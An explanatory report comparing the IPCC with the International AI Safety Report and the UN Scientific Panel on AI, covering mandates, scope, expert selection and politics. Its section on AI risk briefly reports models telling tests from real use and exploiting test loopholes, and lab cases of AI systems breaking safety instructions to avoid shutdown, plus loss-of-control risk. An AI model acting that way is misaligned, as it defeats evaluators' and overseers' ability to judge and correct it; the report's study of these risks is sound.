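# Scientific assessments and AI risk: from expert evidence to national strategy and public debate

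## What a scientific assessment is and how the IPCC links experts to governments

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of what existing research shows, made to inform decisions. The experts read the published work on a question rather than doing new research, weigh conflicting studies, state how sure they are, and publish the result for officials who cannot read thousands of papers themselves. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body of governments that has commissioned and accepted reports on climate science since 1988. Other fields have their own. *From science to policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001) reports that the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the United Nations Environment Programme unveiled in November 1995, ran to over 1,000 pages and involved over 1,500 scientists.

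Two assessments now cover artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report is a series on general-purpose AI, systems that people can use or adapt for a wide range of tasks. Governments asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with guidance from over 100 experts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity under a 2025 General Assembly resolution. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared on 1 July, days before the Global Dialogue, the UN meeting on AI governance where the Panel must present its findings.

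### How an assessment differs from research, advice and regulation

In a scientific assessment, experts judge what existing studies mean together. Economists who measure employment are doing primary research. In the United States, they found that workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%. In Denmark, they found near-zero effects on employment, hours or wages. The members of the United Nations panel assessed this research by comparing the two results, without collecting new data, and concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

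In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) divides the work further, into generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus among experts. (NeurIPS is a large annual conference of AI researchers.) He says that the IPCC has an elaborate process for reaching consensus, whereas the International AI Safety Report is mainly a synthesis, and that its writers would be overloaded if they tried to do both. The distinction is useful when somebody quotes an assessment as "what scientists agree", because a thorough synthesis of a field can show that its researchers disagree.

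An international scientific assessment differs from expert advice to one minister. A chief scientific adviser answers a single government's questions, often within days and in confidence, and may recommend a course of action. Experts working on an international assessment write for many governments at once, follow written procedures, and leave a public record. When the IPCC completes a report, it publishes every review comment with the authors' response.

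An assessment also does not bind anyone. The experts who write it cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market, as a regulator can. UN India's *AI explained* describes the role of the UN Panel as "scientific rather than regulatory". Climate policy has a similar division of roles. IPCC reports provide a basis for the talks at the UN climate conferences, where the countries that signed the climate convention negotiate.

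### The parts of the IPCC

The "Panel" in the IPCC's name consists of governments, whereas the UN Panel on AI consists of individual experts. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and any country that belongs to the WMO or the United Nations may join. It has 195 members, according to its fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024).

Representatives of the IPCC's member governments meet in plenary at least once a year and work by consensus. Hundreds of officials and experts attend these sessions. According to the IPCC, the plenary decides the budget, the work programme, the rules of procedure, and the scope and outline of every report. Between sessions, each government acts through a national focal point, usually an office in a ministry or agency. In Britain, the focal point nominates national experts for IPCC roles and coordinates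 the government's input, according to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*.

The plenary elects a bureau of scientists for one assessment cycle, the several years it takes the IPCC to produce a full set of reports. The seventh cycle began in July 2023. The bureau's 34 members are the chair, three vice-chairs, and the co-chairs and vice-chairs of the groups that write the reports. The IPCC does not pay them, and its rules require a balance among world regions. The bureau advises governments on scientific matters, but its members probably influence the reports' content most by choosing the authors.

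The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how societies can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which mostly means reducing greenhouse gas emissions. A separate task force develops the methods countries use to count their emissions.

Hundreds of volunteer scientists write the reports. Each chapter is usually run by two coordinating lead authors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Lead authors draft the sections, and contributing authors supply text, graphs or data on narrower points. Each chapter also has at least two review editors, who check that the authors deal properly with comments but don't write any of the text. A secretariat in Geneva organises the meetings and manages the trust fund, and each working group has a technical support unit hosted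 by one or more member countries.

### One report from outline to endorsement

Work on a working group report passes back and forth between governments and scientists. The table shows this process, using the stages in the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* and the formal procedures as the IPCC (2013) amended them. "Bureau" here means the bureau members who lead that working group.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
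|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Experts whom governments, observer organisations and bureau members have nominated meet to draft an outline | The bureau chooses the participants |
| Outline | The plenary considers the draft outline, the schedule and the budget | Governments |
| Author selection | Governments, observer organisations and bureau members propose names | The bureau |
| First draft | Authors write; outside experts comment, normally for eight weeks | The authors |
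| Second draft | Authors revise and add a draft summary for policymakers; experts and governments comment, for at least eight weeks | The authors |
| Final draft | Authors revise again; governments send written comments on the summary | The authors, with the working group's co-chairs responsible for the summary |
| Endorsement | Delegates go through the summary with the authors present, and take the chapters as a whole | Governments, first in the working group and then in the plenary |

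Governments have the most power at the start and end of an assessment. They settle the questions before any author starts work, and at the end they decide whether the IPCC will put its name to the result. In between, they act as reviewers, and each government sends one integrated set of comments. The authors must consider every comment but need not adopt it. The lead authors are responsible for the content of the chapters.

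The bureau connects these two kinds of power. Governments elect its members and nominate most of the experts on its lists, but the bureau selects from those lists and may add experts nobody nominated if it knows them through their publications. It has to consider the range of scientific views, the balance of regions and genders, and the mix of newcomers and people with IPCC experience. It then reports to the plenary on how far it met those aims.

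The IPCC has three forms of endorsement. "Approval" means that delegates have discussed and agreed a text line by line, as they do for the summary for policymakers, the short text at the front of a report. "Acceptance", which applies to the chapters, means that delegates regard the text as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated its sentences. "Adoption" is an intermediate form in which delegates agree, section by section, the longer part of the synthesis report, which combines the findings of a whole cycle. Individual sentences in the chapters therefore have only the authority of their authors and reviewers, without the explicit consent that the governments present give to each line of the summary.

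When the IPCC cannot reach consensus, its governing principles (IPCC, 2013) place differing views on science, as appropriate, in the scientific document itself and differing views on policy or procedure in the record of the meeting. A government that objects to a finding because of its economic implications can therefore have its objection recorded, but the rule does not entitle it to space in the scientific text unless it also has a scientific argument.

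### Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

The same separation applies to what authors may write. The IPCC describes its assessments as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Authors may project the climate under different scenarios, describe the risks and discuss what each response would do, but they may not tell governments which response to choose.

The sentence "Faster cuts in carbon dioxide emissions during the 2030s would reduce the warming expected by 2100" meets the rule because it describes the consequence of an option. "Governments should cut carbon dioxide emissions faster during the 2030s" breaks it. A government that thinks such cuts are too expensive can accept the first sentence as true and still decline to make them, but accepting the second would commit it to making them.

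This is much of the practical case for the rule. Oil exporters and low-lying island states will not agree on what to do, but they may agree on the consequences of each option. Another reason for the rule is the limits of scientists' expertise. Whether a given reduction in warming is worth its cost depends on how people value growth, safety and the interests of later generations, and expertise in atmospheric physics does not settle that.

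This separation was less strict when the IPCC began. Its 1988 mandate, as Bommasani quotes it, called for a "comprehensive review and recommendations", including possible elements of a future climate convention. The principles it approved in 1998 and amended up to 2013 require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", but let authors deal objectively with facts relevant to particular policies.

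A single word can easily turn a finding into a recommendation. The members of the United Nations panel say they follow the same rule, yet in discussing how few of the world's languages and cultures current AI systems reflect, they write that "proactive investment is needed". This recommends spending without stating the goal. If they had written that "developers will not serve most of the world's languages without further investment", the sentence would be a claim about consequences that other researchers could test. The lapse is small, and most readers will sympathise with the aim, but a government with other budget priorities could fairly object to the recommendation.

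People outside the expert group may draw conclusions that its members may not. At the launch of the Preliminary Report, UN News (2026) reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the science was there and that "what we do with it is now up to all of us". He then gave governments his own recommendation, "do not wait."

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

An expert group can follow its procedures and still produce a report that nobody uses. In the Global Environmental Assessment project, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and other researchers studied why some assessments influenced decisions and others did not. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, by Cash, Clark and colleagues, sets out three tests that came from that work: salience (their word for relevance), credibility and legitimacy.

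*From regional climate models to usable information* describes information as credible if it meets scientists' own standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, relevant if it meets the needs of decision-makers, and legitimate if it was produced fairly and without bias, taking account of the values, interests and concerns of the different parties. Different people judge each of these qualities, so an assessment can do well with one audience and badly with another. Climate scientists may admire a report that a finance ministry finds useless, and both may think well of a report that poorer countries reject because none of their experts took part.

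Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper about eruption warnings. They argue that an assessment has to pass all three tests at once, for several audiences, and that each test has a threshold. The aim is to have enough of each quality, because maximizing one can push another below its threshold.

Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that too much government involvement can compromise the credibility of the science. He adds that complete isolation from governments can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which helps the summaries' legitimacy because delegates who have agreed to every sentence cannot easily disown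 the text afterwards. But this approval can also reduce credibility, because readers who know that diplomats went over the wording may suspect that they softened it. The IPCC limits the damage by leaving the chapters to the authors, so that doubtful readers can compare the summary with the evidence behind it.

An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, by Oweke's figures, partly because the drafts go through so much review. The UN Panel has to report every year and may issue thematic briefs in between, which receive less scientific scrutiny. A brief on a new AI system that appears within weeks is more relevant to a legislator than a flawless chapter that appears after the vote. But the brief is also more likely to contain a mistake, and one conspicuous mistake can damage the credibility of everything else the same experts publish.

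The UN Panel's membership may also add expertise while reducing legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that four of the Panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Their presence may well improve the technical content, because people who build advanced systems know things about them that outsiders do not. But governments widely agreed in the negotiations that the Panel had to be free of undue industry influence, and Oweke doubts whether that is possible with this membership.

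Cash and colleagues also describe complementarities, where one measure serves several ends without a trade-off. The IPCC's publication of review comments and replies is plausibly an example. Specialists can check how the authors handled a technical objection, and a government can see that they did not ignore its comments. Such measures take staff time and little else, so they are the obvious place for a new assessment body to begin.

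### What "AI risk" covers

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (the effects of widespread deployment on society). The UN Panel arranges its findings by domain, such as the economy, security, human rights and child safety, but most of the harms it describes fit the same three categories.

Malicious use means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. It includes fraud, blackmail, sexual imagery made without consent, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Cyberattacks are among the better-documented cases. During 2025, more evidence emerged that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in real operations. Much of it comes from security analyses by AI companies, which can see how people use their products. This evidence is therefore direct, but outsiders can seldom check it, and it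 reveals little about attackers who use other systems. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether AI will ultimately help attackers more than defenders.

A malfunction occurs when an AI system does harm that no user intended. Ordinary examples are invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. The most extreme is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. They also found that during 2025 it became more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes such judgements harder, and a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. By July 2026, the members of the United Nations panel were reporting accumulating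 evidence that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, already violate instructions. They report that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Because experimenters arrange these settings, the results show that the behaviour can occur but are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Effects on society arise when very many people and firms use AI as intended, so they require neither a malicious user nor a faulty system. The most concrete example so far is the fall in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI. Bengio and colleagues found that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, which is compatible with this fall because a decline among recent entrants to a few occupations hardly changes the national total. Institutions may explain only part of the contrast with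 Denmark, because the American figure covers one age group and the UN Panel doesn't specify an age group for the Danish result. Effects on society also include risks to human autonomy. Tens of millions of people now use AI companion apps, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small minority of these users have become lonelier and see less of other people.

The categories do not determine which risks an assessment includes. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. So two groups of experts may both write about "AI risk" but mean different sets of risks.

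### The evidence dilemma

For all of these risks, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on AI before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late to act. A government that legislates early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but people may suffer serious harm while it waits for conclusive data.

Other fields face this dilemma too, but the speed of AI development makes it harder. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Research on AI's effects takes longer, because somebody has to notice a harm, collect data, rule out other causes and publish. By then, the systems studied may no longer be in use.

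Developers faced the dilemma in 2025 over biological weapons. Several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models might give a novice meaningful help in developing such a weapon. Nobody had shown that they would, and it was hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop a novice. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, accepting that these might prove unnecessary, because the first proof of the danger could have been an attack.

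The two AI assessments describe the dilemma differently. Bengio and colleagues describe the drawbacks of both acting early and waiting. In their executive summary, the UN Panel's members mention only that by the time the evidence exists "it might be too late". A reader who sees only the Panel's version could mistake the dilemma for an argument in favour of early regulation. When both sides are stated, the dilemma leaves open whether acting early or waiting would be worse for any particular risk.

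Experts can tell policymakers how strong the evidence is for each risk. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they draw on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Acting on loss of control therefore requires a minister to rely far more on expert judgement about systems that do not yet exist than acting on cyberattacks does.

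## Deciding who commissions an AI assessment and what it covers

Whoever commissions a scientific assessment decides what the experts study, and some commissioners also keep a say over the wording. The founders of the two AI assessments made different choices on both points, and neither copied the IPCC.

### Three ways to set up an assessment

Governments run the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) much as they run the IPCC. Governments appointed the experts on the UN Panel and then left them to write on their own. A summit mandated the International AI Safety Report, and governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts.

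| Assessment | Who sets the questions | Who controls the text | How long the mandate lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC and IPBES | Member governments, in plenary | Experts write the chapters; governments approve the summaries | No end date |
| UN Panel | The General Assembly sets the subject; the experts choose the themes | The 40 experts | Members serve three years; the Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms at a review scheduled for 2027 |
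| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers, after consultation | The chair and writers | No fixed term; editions have appeared around the AI summits |

Working through a plenary of governments is slow. An IPBES assessment takes about three years, according to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, and IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

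The General Assembly gave itself a much smaller role. Under its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its members' views. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel's experts had collectively chosen the themes of its seven working groups, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

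The Panel's future is less secure than the UN's term "standing mechanism" suggests. The 2027 review falls before the first members' terms end, and Bengio has promised the first full annual report for the same year. Governments may therefore judge the Panel on one preliminary and one full report.

The Safety Report has even less formal protection. Its chair has ultimate responsibility for the text, the writers have full discretion over it, and the governments' nominees give only technical feedback. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, staff the secretariat. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the UK government's agreement to the scientists' complete independence was important to him. Their independence thus seems to depend on that government's consent. A later British minister could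 withdraw the British staff without asking any other country.

### How AI came to have two assessments

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., July 2023) outlined four international bodies that advanced AI might require. One was a Commission on Frontier AI, through which governments would establish a scientific position on the technology's opportunities and risks and how to manage them. It would follow the model of the IPCC, IPBES and the panel that assesses the science of the ozone layer. The other three bodies would set safety standards, widen access to advanced systems and carry out safety research. The team, which included Bengio, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They expected the commission's main difficulties to be the scarcity of research on advanced AI and the politicisation of its work.

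That October, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others called for an international panel on AI safety modelled on the IPCC.

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 commissioned a report, which was much quicker than founding an organisation. Six months later, Bengio and 74 other experts had produced the interim edition, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

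One drawback of a summit mandate is that most of the world's governments had no part in it. Participation can also shrink. An official of the United States Department of Commerce advised on the interim edition, but the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, is not among the nominating countries that Bengio and colleagues list in the 2026 edition.

The UN took longer. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened a temporary advisory body on AI, which ended its work in 2024 by proposing a scientific panel and a global dialogue open to every country. Governments accepted both ideas that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They took another eleven months to agree on the panel's form and adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, by which time the Safety Report had appeared twice.

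### The negotiation over the role of governments

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. In their first draft, of March 2025, they proposed two committees. The Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to define the research areas and oversee every publication. The General Assembly would have elected another 40 people to contribute under the experts' lead. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), from CADE, a civil-society project that followed the process, summarises the proposal. A submission from Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested going further and placing a council of 40 member states beside the experts, to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy.

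The draft of 15 May came closest to an IPCC-style arrangement. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), it provided for a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, where governments would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work, give it input and elect half of the committee that appointed its members. Three weeks later, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) dropped the plenary and left only a yearly conversation with the General Assembly.

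Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, says his side wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance. He says the richer states "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. This is one side's account, but the drafts confirm that negotiators added a channel for governments and then removed it, though they don't show who insisted on either change. The speeches made when the Assembly adopted the text without a vote were consistent with his account. UN Press' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, warned others not to mistake their "considerable flexibility" for a compromise on core priorities. Denmark's delegate said the European Union had consistently put the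 Panel's scientific independence first.

Both sides had reasonable fears. A government that can comment on an expert body's work programme can also pressure it, and the IPCC's approval sessions show how hard delegates will argue over wording. Developing countries use AI systems that companies elsewhere design, and they had reason to doubt that a body without any government oversight would study their problems. Even "independent" experts can be influenced by where they come from, and most of the research they read comes from a few rich countries and their companies.

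The resolution requires two co-chairs and disclosure of members' interests, and it allows working groups and informal consultation with outsiders. It has no rules on who reviews a draft, how members reach a decision or what happens when they disagree. In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary of governments makes such rules. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and settled for a vague text out of political expediency.

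The members therefore had to devise their procedures while they were drafting. In June 2026, less than two weeks before publication, the European Union's delegate was still asking how the Panel handled conflicts of interest and scientific disagreements. The co-chairs replied, among other things, that no single member could veto the majority view. Writing their own rules probably saved the experts months, and it kept governments out of the drafting. But when the Panel publishes something that a powerful government dislikes, that government can attack a procedure it never agreed to.

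Governments also seem to disagree about what they asked for. The resolution calls for a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. But at the June briefing, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India's delegate endorsed that statement and then asked the Panel to avoid prescribing policy. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it.

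### Frontier risks or everything AI does

The Safety Report's scope was narrow from the start and has become narrower. The 2024 interim edition covered only general-purpose AI, because it had advanced particularly fast, and did not try to cover all its benefits. It had six sections on systemic risks, covering jobs, the global AI divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition has two, on labour markets and human autonomy.

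Bengio and colleagues now cover frontier risks, which they call "emerging risks". They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and that other bodies, including the UN Panel, can take on the broader concerns. Their mandate allowed them to choose between the two, since the Bletchley governments' declaration named both frontier problems (misuse, control and cybersecurity) and broader ones (human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy).

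The choice makes sense for a team of about 30 writers, but a minister who wants to know whether software for screening benefit claims discriminates against some applicants must look elsewhere. The boundary is also not entirely consistent. The report kept labour-market effects, which depend on how widely firms use AI as well as on how advanced it is, but dropped privacy, even though more capable systems presumably create new privacy problems.

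The General Assembly asked the UN Panel for much more: the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with no restriction to general-purpose systems. The Panel's working groups deal with the following themes:

- advances in AI itself
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
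- management practices, capacity building and reliability

Much of this breadth has a political explanation. A report about risks alone would not address the main concerns of a government whose citizens have little access to AI. India's delegate made this point at the June briefing, asking for "equal attention" to how developing countries could benefit. Covering more topics also meant treating each in less depth. The Panel's 40 members had about four months between their appointment and publication, and Bengio told the Assembly that a comprehensive first report had been impossible.

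Governments trimmed the mandate in one respect. In February 2025 the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which collected ideas from the first consultations, included assessments of AI capabilities, "horizon scanning", early warnings and new research on gaps in countries' capacity. None of these phrases is in the final resolution, which gives the Panel the task of synthesising and analysing existing research. Yet the UN describes the Panel as an "early-warning system". The difference could matter because, although a working group that reports measured trends in AI capabilities is synthesising research, warning of a danger nobody has yet studied would be work that governments considered and left out. India's delegate has already called for "strict adherence" to the mandate.

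### The exclusion of military AI

The UN Panel may not assess military AI. This limit began with the Global Digital Compact, in which governments confined their commitments to the non-military domain, and negotiators tightened it as they revised the resolution. In the second revision, they mentioned it only when describing the Compact. In the third, they stated that the resolution itself did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. In the fourth, of July 2025, they extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and this wording remained in the final text. Under the earlier wording, experts might have argued that they could still choose military AI as the subject of a thematic brief, but the final text rules that out.

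The exclusion covers autonomous weapons, software that helps commanders select targets, and any use of AI in controlling nuclear forces. It also makes some civilian subjects awkward to assess, because the same general-purpose model can help a company find flaws in its own software and help an army find them in an enemy's. When the European Union suggested topics for thematic briefs, it proposed the malicious use of AI "by non-state actors", which leaves out state intelligence services as well as armies.

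Military uses were probably excluded to secure agreement, since states with advanced forces would hardly have invited a UN body to examine them. The exclusion may also have lost little information, because the Panel works from existing research and armed forces keep much of what they know about their systems secret. Still, independent researchers do publish on military AI, and the Panel could have told governments how good that work is. The Safety Report does not fill this gap, as it has sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks but none on military use. Governments that read both assessments will therefore learn much more about the risks from criminals and faulty products than about the risks they create themselves.

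### How far the comparison with climate holds

Advocates of an "IPCC for AI" argue that AI crosses borders, that most governments lack the expertise to judge it alone, and that governments can negotiate more easily if they agree on the facts. Critics answer that AI differs from the climate in ways that matter for an assessment.

Climate policy uses warming as a common measure. In the Paris Agreement, governments set a target of holding it well below 2°C, and scientists can estimate how a given amount of emissions would affect it. AI has no comparable measure. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged". The leading systems of 2025, for example, reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A minister could not judge how dangerous a system is from an average of such results. This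 is a reason not to copy the form of the IPCC's findings, but it is a weak argument against assessment itself, since IPBES assesses biodiversity without a single measure of it.

The science is also younger. In the interim edition, Bengio described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science", and the contributors said they disagreed on several questions, minor and major. Bommasani replies that scientific consensus does not require AI researchers to agree about everything. Experts can say where they agree and describe the rest as disputed, as IPCC authors do. This seems right, but AI assessments will not give governments conclusions as firm as the IPCC's main ones for some years.

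Private data is a more serious problem. Public weather services and space agencies supply much of the data that climate scientists use, whereas companies hold much of the important evidence about AI. Bommasani notes that researchers still have very little information about basic questions such as what people use AI models for. Oweke adds that industry funding draws research towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. An assessment based on published work will have the same gaps, even if it is done well.

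The speed of AI development also makes assessment difficult. Both AI assessments come out far more often than the IPCC's, but publishing more often does not speed up the research behind them. Bengio told the General Assembly that delegates would not find all the evidence they wanted in the Panel's report because some of that evidence did not exist yet.

The comparison with climate science holds in one respect, because AI has also become a political issue. Bommasani contrasts two speeches by American vice presidents. At the 2023 summit Kamala Harris spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris in 2025 J.D. Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. A body that depends on summits for its mandate is vulnerable to such changes, and the UN offers only limited protection. Bommasani thought the UN Panel's role might be in jeopardy after President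 Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September 2025.

His own answer is to let scientists organise themselves, with NeurIPS, the AI conference, leading the search for scientific consensus on AI policy. It drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024, and AI researchers already trust it, so he expects them to accept a process it designs. He concedes that industry money and staff are prominent there, but believes the conference can manage these conflicts of interest much as it does when reviewing papers. That may underestimate the difficulty, since a wrong decision about a paper harms a company far less than an unwelcome statement about regulation. A conference of AI researchers also has few of the economists, lawyers and doctors who sit on the UN Panel, and no government has asked for its opinion. NeurIPS could plausibly settle technical questions, such as how far to trust a type of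 safety test, and the two assessments could then report the answers.

### Whether two assessments duplicate each other

In 2024, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford anticipated the present arrangement by proposing two tracks: a broad assessment under the UN with wide participation, and a narrower report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI. They thought no single body was likely to be inclusive as well as fast and rigorous.

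The two assessments overlap. Both cover AI capabilities, cyberattacks, employment, human autonomy and loss of control, and they draw on the same literature. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. Amandeep Gill, who was the UN's adviser to the interim Safety Report, now coordinates the Panel's secretariat. So when the two bodies reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. The overlap also takes up the time of scarce experts. Most Panel members attended two or three meetings a week while drafting.

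Bommasani argues that parallel work is usually beneficial even when redundant, but that parallel attempts to form a consensus can fragment the expert view they are meant to unite. By his account, the Safety Report is a synthesis and the UN Panel seeks agreement among its members, so the two can coexist. They may even correct each other. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments should read the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Safety Report does not need the agreement of a panel chosen for regional balance, so it has more room to set out a contested risk in detail.

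On balance the two assessments complement each other, mainly because Bengio and colleagues dropped subjects that the Panel covers. No agreement between the two bodies enforces this division, so it depends on Bengio and colleagues continuing to leave those subjects out. It also makes each assessment more dependent on the other. If governments let the Panel lapse after the 2027 review, AI's effects on privacy, bias and the environment will have no regular international assessment unless the Safety Report covers them again.

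## Choosing the experts and getting access to evidence

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors from 66 countries. The UN Panel has 40 members to cover all of AI, and the 2026 Safety Report had 33 writers under its chair. With so few places, it matters more who fills each one and who pays them. It also matters what they can read, because much of the important evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it.

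### How each body chooses its experts

| Assessment | Who puts names forward | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, observer organisations and bureau members | The bureau |
| UN Panel | The candidates themselves, in an open call; governments may also nominate | The Secretary-General draws up a list; the General Assembly appoints |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international organisations, for the advisory panel only | The chair, for the writing team |

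The UN held its open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital office and UNESCO reviewed them. The UN General Assembly had told him to look for outstanding expertise and a balance of regions and genders. It had also excluded UN employees and allowed no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. He recommended 19 women and 21 men.

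An open call lets scientists apply even if their own governments would never nominate them, perhaps because they have criticised official policy. But someone then has to choose 40 people from 2,600 candidates. The United Nations lists the selection criteria in its FAQ but does not explain how the reviewers ranked the candidates, whereas the IPCC's bureau has to report to governments on its choices.

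The Safety Report's writers come from universities, think tanks and research organisations, nearly all of them in North America or Europe. The main exception is Concordia AI, in Beijing. The advisory panel has wider representation, and Bengio and colleagues list Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines among its nominating countries. An adviser from Kenya can correct a mistake about East Africa, but only in a draft that others have already planned and written. The report also had a separate group of senior advisers, two of whom, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, now sit on the UN Panel with Bengio.

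### The vote on the UN Panel's members

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to AP (2026).

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticized "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Her objection about overreach would apply whoever the members were, and it is hard to reconcile with the Panel's lack of power to make rules. Her complaint about transparency is stronger, because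 the UN has explained little about the final choice.

According to the UN's account of the meeting, Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, because of his links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose one candidate without withholding its support from the other 39. It still joined the statement by Cyprus, on behalf of the European Union and other countries, welcoming the Panel.

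Britain's delegate voted in favour but urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

Despite the American vote, the Panel's members include Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. But the vote may make the Panel's work harder, because several of the leading AI developers are American and the Panel depends on their willingness to share information.

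Despite the cap on nationality, the Panel is also less evenly spread across countries than a government would think from counting members' nationalities. According to the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, the experts listed for Senegal, Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis work at American universities. Those listed for Ethiopia, France and Italy, and one of the two listed for Germany, work for American-owned companies. The expert listed for Pakistan works for PATH, a health non-profit based in Seattle. Including the two American citizens, at least 11 of the 40 members, more than a quarter, have a main employer that is American. Many of these people still know their home countries well, and the Ethiopian member runs a laboratory in Kenya.

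### The case for and against company experts

An expert has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from what an assessment concludes. This can matter even if the expert is honest. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of such conflicts may undermine a report "however competent a panel may be".

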